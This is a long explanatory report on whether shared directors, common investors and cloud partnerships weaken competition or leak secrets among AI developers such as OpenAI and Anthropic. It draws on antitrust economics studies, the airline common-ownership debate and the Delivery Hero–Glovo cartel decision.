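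Gopalan and colleagues also checked how often linked companies had taken part in cartels that led to convictions. In any given year, 0.058 percent of pairs that shared a director were in one, compared with 0.061 percent of pairs with an indirect link and 0.017 percent of pairs one step further apart. Cartels are therefore more common among closely connected companies, but still very rare. Only 10 to 30 percent of cartels are ever detected, but even allowing for that, fewer than one in a hundred pairs with a shared director would be in one. Jessica Jeffers, one of Herrera-Caicedo's coauthors, told HEC Paris that regulators could use shared leaders as a signal of where to look for collusion. That might be useful in an industry already under suspicion, but elsewhere nearly all the pairs flagged this way would not be colluding.

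### Fewer employees move between linked companies

Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues studied companies that had been caught colluding. Begley and colleagues looked for signs of collusion across 979 listed American companies, using the résumés of about 20 million workers from 2004 to 2017.

They found that when two companies began to share a director, the number of people moving from one to the other fell by 18.3 percent, compared with moves between either company and others. In the average pair, that is one or two fewer recorded moves a year in each direction. The decline began in the first full year after the appointment. The decline was 23 percent for highly skilled workers and 12 percent for less skilled ones, which would make sense if companies are trying to keep the people who are hardest to replace.

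The fall was also much larger in states that do little to enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Companies that can keep employees by contract have less need for an informal understanding.

These companies weren't necessarily breaking the law. A company may decide not to call another company's staff, as long as the two haven't agreed on it. A shared director could make each company confident that the other will also hold back. Begley and colleagues can't tell whether this happened or the companies secretly agreed, because they have no records of what the directors said.

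The number of moves didn't recover after the companies stopped sharing a director, which fits the theory less well. Begley and colleagues suggest that both companies were happy to leave things as they were. That is possible, but the number would also have stayed low if the companies had grown apart for some other reason. The researchers did find that neither the companies' products nor their staff's skills suddenly became less similar when the link began.

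It is also unclear how much these links reduce pay. Gopalan and colleagues found no significant change in companies' wage bills after the companies formed links with rivals.

### Research and new products

AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so the effect of shared directors on research may matter more than their effect on prices. The studies disagree about the effect on research.

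Geng, Hau and colleagues (2026) used a change in state law to study board overlap in *On the Purpose of New Board Overlap Enabled by Corporate Opportunity Waivers*. Directors who come across a business opportunity normally owe it to their company, so someone who serves two companies in the same industry risks being sued. Since 2000, Delaware and eight other states have let companies waive this duty. The change was meant to help startups raise money, but it also applied to large companies. Among companies that do a lot of research, it led to about one additional board link with a company in the same industry for every five companies.

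Geng and colleagues asked why companies formed these links. The new links connected companies whose research threatened each other's sales, and spending on research fell. If the purpose had been to cooperate on research, the links should have connected companies whose research was useful to each other, and spending should have risen. The companies' product ranges also grew more slowly and became more distinct, as if they were avoiding competition with each other. Profits rose, but mainly because production costs fell while sales stayed about the same, which looks more like an end to expensive rivalry than like price fixing.

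Using supermarket data, Gopalan and colleagues similarly found that companies introduced about two fewer new products per quarter once they began to share a leader with a rival. But among listed companies generally, they found no significant change in research spending or patents.

Poberejsky reaches a conclusion more favorable to shared directors. He studied cases in which a company lost a shared director for reasons unrelated to the company's performance, such as the director's death. The company's return on assets fell by about 3 percentage points, or a quarter of its earnings, so the link had evidently been valuable. The two rivals' research then became more similar, and both produced fewer patents. His explanation is that a shared director who knows one company is close to a breakthrough can steer the other toward different research, so that it doesn't waste effort on a race it would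 lose.

Poberejsky and Geng and colleagues agree that rivals with a shared director stay further apart. They disagree about whether this is good for research. Even if Poberejsky is right that it leads to more patents, customers may end up with only one company offering each product, and it can charge more. (Other economists have found that links between boards make rivals' products more alike, probably because secrets leak.)

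### Would this happen among AI developers?

The most likely kind of collusion is an agreement about hiring. Only a few companies train leading models, and they compete for a small number of experienced researchers, who take valuable knowledge with them when they leave. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in California, which has long refused to enforce non-compete clauses, so they can't rely on contracts to keep people. They could detect cheating on a hiring agreement without a shared director, because employees tend to mention it when a competitor tries to recruit them.

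Rapid change wouldn't necessarily prevent such an agreement. Silicon Valley was also changing fast in 2005, and the shortage of engineers that came with its growth made the agreements attractive. A promise not to call each other's staff remains just as clear after either company releases a new model. The agreement also doesn't have to include the whole industry. A price cartel fails if an outsider undercuts it, but two developers would each lose fewer people by not recruiting from each other, even if every other company kept calling their staff.

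Fixing prices would be much harder. Models improve so quickly that developers would have to keep renegotiating what each one should cost. In the example with three developers, a cartel whose members took six months to discover secret discounts had to last more than eighteen months to be worthwhile. Few people in AI would feel confident predicting the market that far ahead, and a developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals by then has little to fear from a price war. A shared director who could spot the discounts within a month would make a short-lived cartel more practical. But new developers can still enter, and customers can switch to models that anyone may download and run.

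The legal risk has also grown. According to Begley and colleagues, the Silicon Valley companies faced only civil lawsuits over their no-poach agreements, but regulators have warned since 2016 that they intend to treat such agreements as crimes.

For now, the leading developers mostly lack the kind of link these studies measured, because they are connected mainly through investors. None of the studies measured what happens when two partners of one investment firm sit on rival boards. Similar effects are plausible, but unlike a single director on both boards, the partners would have to pass information to each other.

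Neither of the two public Section 8 cases in the AI industry has led to a finding of collusion. The closest precedent is still the no-poach case, which involved some of the same companies. Apple's no-poach partners included Google and Nvidia.

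## Do shared investors weaken competition between AI developers?

Shared investors probably do little to weaken competition between the leading AI developers now. Most of them have few or no votes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and those that sell chips or computing power gain when developers try to outdo each other. Investors that also sell competing models are more worrying, because they could gain a lot from even slight influence over a developer.

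### How much should a company care about its rival's profits?

An investor who buys shares gets a claim on the company's profits and some control over its managers, but not necessarily in equal amounts. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out a framework for analyzing the two. Economists use it to calculate a profit weight, which is how much a company's managers value a dollar of a rival's profit compared with a dollar of their own company's profit.

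Suppose developers A and B compete, and A's managers try to please A's owners, paying more attention to those with more votes. Call an owner's voting weight in A $v_i$, the owner's share of A's profits $a_i$, and the same owner's share of B's profits $b_i$. The owner receives $a_i$ times A's profit plus $b_i$ times B's profit. The managers multiply each owner's income by $v_i$ and add up the results. In that total, A's profit is multiplied by the sum of all the $v_i a_i$ and B's profit by the sum of all the $v_i b_i$. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the weight on B's profit:

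$$w = \frac{\sum_i v_i b_i}{\sum_i v_i a_i}$$

If the weight is zero, A's managers ignore what happens to B. If it is one, they care about both companies equally, as they would after a merger.

For example, suppose an investment fund has 10 percent of the profits of both A and B. A's founders have 10 percent of A's profits and none of B's, and every other owner has a tiny amount. With one vote per share, the fund contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the top of the fraction, and the fund and the founders each contribute 0.01 to the bottom. The weight is therefore 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. The other owners add almost nothing to the top or bottom, because their voting weights and profit shares are both tiny.

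Now suppose the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes and the fund has 5 percent, while everyone's share of the profits stays the same. The top of the fraction is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the bottom is 0.005 + 0.0501 = 0.0551, so the weight falls to about 0.09.

A's managers are considering a price cut that would earn A $30 million and cost B $70 million. (B loses more than A gains because some of the money stays with customers.)

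| Votes in A | Weight on B's profit | Value of the price cut to A's managers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share: fund 10%, founders 10% | 0.5 | 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −$5 million | Keep the price |
| Founders 50.1%, fund 5% | 0.09 | 30 − 0.09 × 70 = about $24 million | Cut the price |

The fund would lose money from the price cut in either case, because it would gain $3 million from A and lose $7 million from B. The founders would gain $3 million and lose nothing. The cases differ in how much A's managers listen to the fund and to the founders.

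The answer depends heavily on how one converts votes into influence. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, point out that the usual assumption oddly gives someone with 51 percent of the votes less than full control of the company. They prefer an index that counts how often an owner's votes would decide an election. Founders with 50.1 percent decide every election and the fund none, so the weight in the second row would be zero instead of 0.09.

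The small shareholders are a bigger problem. Together they own 80 percent of A in the example, but the formula gives them almost no influence because each one is tiny. Managers who want to keep their jobs may well think of them as a single group that owns no part of B. If A's managers did, the weight with one vote per share would drop from 0.5 to about 0.015, and A would cut its price.

Because the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, the formula gives a weight of zero for OpenAI unless the Foundation itself owns shares in a rival. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent of the general votes has much the same effect. The formula can't predict what the trustees of the trust that elects the other four directors will do, because they have control but are supposed to have no claim on the profits.

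### Index funds and air fares

The best-known evidence that common ownership affects prices comes from American airlines. Each route is a small market with its own fares, and detailed fare data are public. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested whether fares on a route rose when the airlines flying it came to have more owners in common.

The airline study measured common ownership by multiplying the market shares of each pair of airlines by the weight each airline puts on the other's profit, then adding up the results. On a route that two airlines split evenly, with each putting a weight of 0.5 on the other's profit, this comes to 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5 = 2,500 points. A full merger of the two would add 5,000 points to the standard measure of concentration, so by this measure common ownership would take the route halfway to a monopoly.

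"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" estimated that fares on the average US airline route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. That is a large increase for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4 percent in 2015. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, so the higher fares weren't simply the result of investors buying shares in airlines whose routes were about to become popular.

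Azar and his coauthors also estimated the effect of common ownership on fares using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. Airlines were only a small part of either portfolio, so BlackRock is unlikely to have made the purchase because of expected changes in fares. With this method, they estimated that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10 to 12 percent. But the purchase itself raised fares by only about half a percent, so the larger figure is extrapolated from a change about a twentieth of its size.

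Shared investors could weaken competition between airlines without asking any of them to raise fares. Azar and colleagues suggest that diversified owners may fail to push for tougher competition, which lets managers avoid the effort of competing hard. An investor with a large stake in one airline and none in its rivals would be more likely to push.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the result is probably spurious, mainly because the measure mixes ownership with market shares. If the two airlines in the example go from an even split of the market to 80 and 20 percent, the measure falls from 2,500 to 1,600 points even if nobody buys or sells stock. Fares could then appear to follow ownership when they are really connected with market shares. To test this, Dennis and his coauthors reran the analysis,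 replacing one half of the measure at a time with false data. The link to fares remained when the ownership data were false but disappeared when the market shares were false.

Dennis and colleagues also objected that the original analysis assumed shareholders kept full control of airlines operating in bankruptcy. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied. The link weakened considerably when they dropped that assumption. It also became statistically insignificant when they assumed that investors influence managers by threatening to sell their shares rather than by voting.

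In their reply, *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"* (2022), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found a flaw in the test with false market shares. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves. The test set the departed airline's share to zero but left the other's at 50 percent, though it now had the whole route. The supposedly fixed market shares therefore changed whenever an airline entered or left a route. Azar and colleagues corrected this by looking only at changes in ownership among airlines that were present in both quarters. Ownership then predicted fares even more strongly than in their original analysis. Dennis and colleagues answered with a "surrebuttal", maintaining in its title that there are no such effects.

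The reply seems right about the flaw, because the arithmetic is easy to check. That answers the main objection to the correlation, but the result still depends on assumptions about bankrupt airlines and how shareholders exert control.

The findings later changed in a way that matters more for AI. Azar and Xavier Vives reanalyzed the airline data, separating the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, from other shareholders. Common ownership by the other shareholders was associated with higher fares, and common ownership by the big three with lower fares, although the result for the big three wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

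Azar and Vives explain this by noting that index funds own shares in nearly every listed company, including hotels, which benefit from cheaper flights. In their model, a company with a quarter of its market has a markup 60 percent higher than without common ownership if its managers put a weight of 0.2 on their direct rivals' profits and none on other companies' profits. Its markup is 20 percent lower than without common ownership if they put a weight of 0.2 on the profits of every other company in the economy.

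This reasoning probably applies better to AI than to flights, because companies in almost every industry buy AI. A fund that owns Microsoft and Alphabet also owns thousands of their customers. BlackRock's Barbara Novick argued similarly in 2019 that funds that own the whole market don't benefit from less competition. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the airline data partly support her. But the technology giants make up a large part of these funds, and cheap AI could hurt some of the other companies they own, such as software makers.

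The funds' votes also matter less at Alphabet and Meta, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, through shares with extra votes. If index funds influence any of the large AI companies, it is more likely to be Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, where no single shareholder has similar control.

American courts have begun to consider whether index funds can break antitrust law this way. Mayer Brown's *Commission cartel decision delivers important takeaway* (2025) reports that on August 1, 2025, a federal court refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which several states accuse BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using minority stakes in competing coal companies to restrict output. The court decided only that the accusation was plausible enough for the case to continue, and the states accuse the investors of actively using their shares, not just owning them.

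### Venture capital firms

A venture capital firm owns larger stakes in fewer companies than an index fund does, and its partners often sit on those companies' boards. Miles and colleagues think this makes it much easier to see how shared ownership could weaken competition. An index fund manager may have little contact with a company, whereas a director's job is to help run it.

But sharing an investor with another company in its industry can also help a startup. Like Geng and colleagues, Ofer Eldar and Jillian Grennan studied the effects of state laws that made it safer for one director to serve several companies in the same industry (*Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, 2023). The startups that benefited raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to reach a successful sale or stock market listing.

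Eldar and Grennan's study doesn't settle whether competition suffered. As Miles and colleagues note, it shows that directors served several startups in the same industry, but not that those startups competed. Even if they did, faster growth can occur alongside weaker competition, because two startups may both do well by competing less with each other.

Research on drug development shows more directly how an investor acts when two of its companies compete. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), by Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, examined individual drug projects at venture-backed startups. When a venture capital firm had stakes in competing startups, it tended to hold back the project that was behind, give that startup less money, or steer it toward different research. The effect was stronger when the projects used similar technology. This avoids paying to develop the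 same thing twice, but patients may end up with one drug instead of two.

These findings are compatible, since a venture capital firm may help the average startup it owns while discouraging the ones that threaten its best investment. The profit weight is consistent with this. Suppose a firm owns 2 percent of developer A and 0.5 percent of developer B. If A makes the price cut from the earlier example, the firm gains $600,000 on A and loses $350,000 on B, so it has no reason to discourage A. If B makes an equivalent cut at A's expense, the firm gains $150,000 on B and loses $1.4 million on A, so it would prefer B to hold back.

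Some venture capital firms probably have unequal interests of this kind in AI. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reports that at least four venture capital firms were in line to make at least ten times their money on Anthropic when its shares began trading in November 2026. A firm that invested early in Anthropic and much later in a rival would typically have bought a bigger share of Anthropic than of the rival for each dollar.

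It is less clear that a shared investor could hold back an AI developer. A drug startup may depend on a few investors for its next funding round, but a leading AI developer raises billions from dozens of them and can replace one that refuses to invest. The danger is greater for a small developer with two or three main investors, especially if one of them has a director on the developer's board and a larger stake in a competitor that is ahead.

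### How a minority stake helped a food delivery cartel

In June 2025 the European Commission fined two food delivery companies a total of €329 million for running a cartel that grew out of an investment. Delivery Hero's fine was €223 million and Glovo's was about €106 million, according to Fortune (2025). Both companies admitted the conduct described in the decision as part of a settlement.

Delivery Hero bought 15 percent of Glovo in July 2018. It then bought more in several steps, without gaining control until July 2022. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes how the cartel developed:

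- The investment contracts themselves contained promises not to hire each other's managers and other key employees. By October 2018 the companies had agreed not to approach any of each other's employees. (Delivery riders, who were mostly self-employed, weren't covered.)
- From September 2018 they exchanged information about current and planned prices, capacity, costs and strategy.
- From January 2020 they divided up Europe. Each stayed out of countries where the other already operated, and they coordinated who would enter new ones. Where they overlapped, they removed the overlap by buying and selling businesses.

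Delivery Hero's financial investment in Glovo led to the right to appoint one member of Glovo's board, and later two. Mayer Brown says that discussions and documents from board meetings regularly reached Delivery Hero's managers. This information made it easier for the two companies to stop competing.

But the stake wasn't enough by itself. Delivery Hero held it throughout 2019, yet the companies exchanged much less information that year because they disagreed about where each should expand. The board papers were also only one of several channels, since employees at various levels were in contact and shared information in both directions. Mayer Brown thinks the Commission could probably have punished the same conduct even if Delivery Hero had owned no shares.

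European law doesn't forbid a company from owning part of a competitor, but the Commission objected to how Delivery Hero used its stake. The Commission didn't have to measure the cartel's effect on prices, because it treated all three kinds of conduct as harmful by their nature. The decision shows how a minority stake can help a cartel, but not how often this happens or how much more customers paid as a result.

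Amazon and Google own about as much of Anthropic as Delivery Hero first bought of Glovo. They have no directors on Anthropic's board, so they don't get its board papers that way, as Delivery Hero got Glovo's. But they do have contracts with Anthropic, and Glovo's troubles began with a contract. Mayer Brown notes that promises not to hire key employees are fairly routine when one company invests in another. Such a promise between an AI developer and a cloud company that also trains models would cover some of the people both most want to employ.

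### Investors that also sell models, chips or computing power

When a company invests in a competitor without getting any votes, the investor has a reason to compete less hard, but the competitor doesn't. Suppose Google could make a price cut that would earn it $30 million and cost Anthropic $70 million. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so it would lose about $9 million on its shares and still come out $21 million ahead. The price cut would stop being worthwhile only if Google owned more than about 43 percent of Anthropic. Even Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, 27 percent in October 2025, was well short of that. Stakes of this size should change only close decisions.

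The risk to competition is greater when an investor can influence the developer. Hunold and Schluetter argue that when a corporate investor can influence a company, the effect is the same as if that company had a financial interest in its investor. Suppose B owns 10 percent of A and has a tenth of the influence over A's managers, while the founders own another 10 percent and have the rest of the influence. The profit weight that A's managers put on B is a fraction. The top adds up each shareholder's influence times its share of B's profit, and the bottom does the same for A's profit. B keeps all of its own profit, so the top is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The bottom is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1. The weight is therefore one, as if the companies had merged. If B were replaced by a fund with the same influence that owned 10 percent of each company, the weight would be 0.1.

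The formula probably gives too large an effect here, since founders with nine-tenths of the influence would presumably refuse to run their company for a competitor's benefit. But it explains why a modest amount of influence matters more when the investor is a competitor than when it is a fund. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no general votes, so they would have to get that influence from their cloud contracts.

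Those contracts also give them a reason to want Anthropic to grow. Suppose Anthropic cuts its prices and takes $70 million of profit from Google's own models. To serve the extra customers, it rents another $200 million of computing from Google, on which Google makes $80 million. Google is $10 million better off, before counting any change in the value of its shares in Anthropic. Whether a cloud company wants a developer to compete harder depends on numbers like these, which differ between companies. Google has more to lose from competition with its own models than a cloud company whose models sell poorly.

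A supplier can also favor the developer it has invested in. When computing power is scarce, a cloud company could give that developer first claim on new data centers. Shared investors help with this problem. Microsoft and Amazon have both invested in OpenAI and in Anthropic, so each has less reason to withhold computing power from either developer than if it had invested only in the other.

Of the shared investors, Nvidia perhaps has the least interest in weaker competition between AI developers. It has stakes in several of them, but its profits come mostly from selling chips, and rivalry between its customers increases those sales. If two developers each spend $10 billion on chips to beat the other, an investor that owned equal parts of both might wish they had built one model and shared it, whereas Nvidia sells up to $20 billion of chips. Nvidia's interests conflict with the developers'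 when they design their own chips or rent Google's. It might then try to use its investments to keep them as customers, which would weaken competition between chipmakers more than between AI developers.

### Prices, releases and hiring

OpenAI and Anthropic compete intensely even though they share Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as investors, so shared investors probably haven't seriously weakened competition between them. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without their rivalry.

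OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025. That November, Nvidia, which already had a stake in OpenAI, announced that it would invest in Anthropic too. Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of the previous Opus model. Anthropic had presumably settled the price before the announcement, so the timing is weak evidence of how Nvidia's investment affected later decisions. But the price cut suggests that Anthropic did not expect a shared investor to object to lower prices.

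Price cuts are weaker evidence of competition in AI than in most industries, because the cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling. Even a monopolist would pass on some of the savings. To tell whether competition had weakened, researchers would need to know whether prices fell more slowly than costs, but developers don't publish what each model costs to run.

The timing of releases is harder to explain by falling costs. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on August 5, 2025. Companies that had agreed to compete less would more likely take turns releasing them, so that each had the best model on the market for a while.

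Developers also keep hiring from companies with the same investors. In January 2026, OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found another AI developer, Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia had invested in both companies. A few well-known moves can't rule out a narrower agreement not to hire, such as one covering a single research team. The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements stayed secret for years while many engineers changed jobs.

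Fierce rivalry also doesn't prove that shared investors have had no effect, since the developers might have competed even harder without them. The airline researchers could compare thousands of changes on different routes. There are only a few leading AI developers, and their investors, products and costs have all changed at once, so nobody can make a similar comparison for them. An effect of 3 to 7 percent on prices, like the one Azar and his coauthors estimated for air fares, would be impossible to detect among price cuts of two-thirds or more.

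## Do secrets leak through shared directors and investors?

Some secrets probably leak this way, but nobody has documented a director or financial investor carrying an AI capability from one developer to another. Research on other industries suggests that technologies spread faster among rivals whose boards overlap. In AI, technical secrets mostly pass between companies by agreement. Developers have given cloud companies access to their models and methods in return for money and computing power.

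### Which secrets reach whom

A developer's strategy includes its prices, release dates and computing budget. A rival that learned these could match a price cut or release its own model first, but the information is soon out of date. A release date, for example, is no longer useful to a rival once the model is out. Directors and observers usually hear the main points of the strategy, and investors with information rights often receive revenue figures and forecasts.

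Boards don't hear everything, though. Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, agreed in testimony that one reason was that he had not told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*).

Tests of unreleased models show what will soon be possible. Safety tests can show an attacker which safeguards fail, though sharing the results could help another developer make its models safer. Some outsiders see new models well before the public. OpenAI's directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Microsoft's senior researchers saw one at Bill Gates's house that August, nearly seven months before the model's release, according to a draft book by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Possible investors may also see models early. In October 2022 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told colleagues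 that he would demonstrate "dv3", presumably a new language model, to Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and ask whether he wanted to buy shares.

Training methods include how a developer chooses its data, sets up a training run and rescues one that is failing. Few directors could explain these in enough detail for anyone to copy them, but a director could pass on a conclusion. Suppose a developer is considering three ways to train a model, each costs $100 million to test, and only one works. If it tests them in random order until one works, it will spend $200 million on average. A director who mentions which one worked for a rival saves it $100 million on average, even if the director doesn't understand why it worked.

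Model weights are the numbers that determine a model's outputs, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Directors and financial investors normally have no reason to receive them. A cloud company may store a developer's weights on its servers, but it needs a license to use them for its own purposes.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Directors and observers | Financial investors | Cloud partners |
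|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and release plans | Match prices, release first | Usually the main points | Often revenue and forecasts | Often revenue, usage and computing needs |
| Unreleased capabilities and safety results | Choose better research goals, find weaknesses | Summaries and some demonstrations | Occasionally a demonstration | Sometimes the model itself |
| Training methods | Copy or improve its own training | Conclusions, rarely the details | Normally nothing | Details, under some contracts |
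| Model weights | Run the model | Normally nothing | Normally nothing | Whatever the license and hosting contract allow |

### What happened in other industries

A director can leak information without meaning to. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Boards Lead to Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Innovation* (2023) points out that directors have a duty to tell their companies about important business matters, and that a shared director may have inside information from both companies. A director who has watched one company abandon a project might advise the other against a similar one, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from.

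*Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding* (Cabezon and Hoberg, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether secrets leak between competitors through shared directors. It covers 4,260 listed companies between 1990 and 2019. Cabezon and Hoberg used the product descriptions in annual reports to identify each company's closest rivals, then counted how many pairs of those rivals shared a director. The percentage of pairs that share one is the density of the network around that company. For example, a company with ten close rivals has 45 pairs of rivals, so if nine pairs share a director, the density is 20 percent. The actual average was only about 1.2 percent in a 2023 draft of the paper, which used a slightly larger sample.

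When the network around a company was denser, its products became more like its rivals' products, and its profits and market value fell relative to its assets. It also spent more on research without producing more valuable inventions. Cabezon and Hoberg think companies spent the money catching up with ideas already circulating among their rivals.

Struggling companies might choose more connected directors, so Cabezon and Hoberg looked for changes that individual companies hadn't chosen. In 2004 ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, began recommending votes against directors who sat on more than six listed companies' boards, or more than three if they also ran a company. This changed how connected some industries were, and companies' results changed as the leak theory predicts. The effects were also stronger where more of a company's rivals were in states whose laws let companies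 waive directors' duty to hand over business opportunities. Geng and colleagues studied the same laws but found that research spending fell. Both results could be right, because Geng and colleagues studied companies that formed new links after the laws changed, whereas Cabezon and Hoberg measured links among all of a company's rivals.

Cabezon and Hoberg also tried to observe the leaks more directly by tracking when each company first discussed any of 699 technologies in its annual reports. A company was more likely to mention a technology if its rivals had mentioned it the year before, especially if those rivals shared many directors. The pattern was strongest where the waiver laws had also made it less risky for directors to pass on what they knew.

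This is suggestive, but annual reports are public. By the time a company mentioned a technology, its rivals had already disclosed that they were using it. The test shows that companies adopt technologies faster when boards overlap, and leaks are one possible reason. Shared directors could also make a board more confident about adopting something it had read about, and companies in some industries may be both better connected and quicker to copy each other. In the 2023 draft, the results were similar when Cabezon and Hoberg replaced shared board seats with other ties, such as directors who had worked at the same university, charity or club. If secrets leak just as easily through those ties, forbidding shared directors would stop only some of the leaks.

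Cabezon and Hoberg use a model to explain why companies would tolerate a network that makes them all poorer. In the model, rivals often make the same discovery independently. Suppose there are four developers and two discoveries, each made by two of the developers. Turning a discovery into a product costs $4 million. Before subtracting that cost, a product earns each seller $25 million if two developers sell it, or $9 million if all four do.

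| Situation | Profit of one developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody shares a director | 25 − 4 = $21 million |
| All four are in a leaky network | 2 × (9 − 4) = $10 million |
| The other three are in the network, but this developer isn't | 9 − 4 = $5 million |

A developer that leaves the network loses access to the other discovery without protecting its own, because the other company that made the same discovery still leaks it. Each developer is therefore better off staying, even though all four would earn more without the network.

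The model depends on rivals making similar discoveries at about the same time, which seems a reasonable description of AI. But since the leading developers share no directors, the findings are more relevant to smaller developers whose investors put people on several boards.

Cabezon and Hoberg found the opposite among companies that were related but did not compete directly. When those companies shared more directors, their products became more distinctive and their profits rose, perhaps because each could use the other's ideas without taking its customers. A cloud company and an AI developer might benefit similarly from each other's information, but the large cloud companies also train competing models.

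### Investors that want to learn

A company may invest in a startup partly to find out what the startup is doing. In *Coopting Disruption*, Lemley and Wansley (2024) argue that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft identify technologies that might threaten them and use investments to influence the startups developing them. The large companies also control how much access the startups get to resources they need. If a startup still becomes a threat, they buy it and use its people and technology for their own products.

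Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* offers some evidence that companies invest in startups to learn from them. Companies tended to begin investing after their own innovation deteriorated. They chose startups that worked on similar technology but had different knowledge, used what the startups produced, and closed their investment divisions once their own innovation recovered. Learning from a startup doesn't necessarily hurt it, and many startups presumably accept the arrangement because they need the money.

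Microsoft's investment in OpenAI looks similar in some ways. Heath reports that Nadella testified that he saw other companies achieving things in AI and wondered how Microsoft could compete. Microsoft invested, used OpenAI's models in its products and later began training advanced models of its own. But OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the industry, as did Anthropic, with money from Amazon and Google. If the cloud companies meant to keep these startups from threatening them, they haven't succeeded.

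### What cloud companies learned from OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public account of these arrangements is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff used their legal power to demand contracts and internal documents, which the companies supplied until September 2024. To protect confidential information, the staff often described what happened in "at least one" partnership without naming it. They took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

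Some of the rights the staff found would be valuable to any investor. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. At least one cloud company received customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data.

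Microsoft didn't need a board seat to get information from OpenAI. When it gave up its observer seat in July 2024, a spokesperson said it would continue to receive information from the company. OpenAI also planned regular meetings with its main partners and investors. Board papers may therefore have been one of Microsoft's less important sources of information about OpenAI.

The technical access went much further than a director's would. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, including models and the methods for developing them. An early plan for one partnership listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the companies might share. (Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model.)

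At least one partnership also placed employees of one company inside the other's teams, where they could spend most of their working time. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. According to Heath, Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft could place up to 10 employees at OpenAI under a 2021 agreement and up to 20 under a 2023 agreement.

At least one cloud company had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. Another document discussed the risk of "cloning" a partner's research. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to learn until it could build a competitive model itself. These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence of what they gained, because the staff didn't measure whether anyone's models improved.

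Information also flowed toward the developers, who received technical help from their partners' engineers. At least one sought training data from its partner's products. Developers also advised cloud companies on the design of new chips, which helped the cloud companies and could give the developers hardware better suited to their models. One cloud company described its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what equipment AI would need. Such a forecast could help a cloud company build the right data center, but could also reveal how large a model its partner intended to train.

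A cloud company can learn about a developer's business even if the two aren't partners. Cloud companies run marketplaces where customers can choose among models from many developers, including the cloud companies themselves. The operator can see which models customers use and how that changes over time, which a rival without a marketplace would have to guess. FTC staff found that at least one company used such data to make business decisions.

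### The current contracts

According to OpenAI, the agreement it renegotiated with Microsoft in October 2025 gives Microsoft a license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. These research rights include models that OpenAI builds only for its own use. Microsoft's rights to model weights and architecture are separate and continue after the research rights end.

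Microsoft's contract with OpenAI covers training methods and weights, the two kinds of secret that a shared director is least able to pass on. In November 2023, after Altman's dismissal, Nadella had already boasted that Microsoft could continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license to the models and products was no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft didn't mention the research methods in the announcement, so the October 2025 terms may still apply to them.

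Microsoft has become a more direct competitor. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes a family of models Microsoft trained itself, and remarks that OpenAI effectively helped to train its biggest rival. Microsoft's rights make this plausible, but a company with its money and staff might have built the same models without them. Microsoft also took a long time to build them, given how much it could see. Perhaps secrets are less useful without the people who discovered them, or perhaps Microsoft saw little point in duplicating models it could already use. Executives at one of the cloud companies in the FTC study agreed that spending twice on generative AI didn't make sense.

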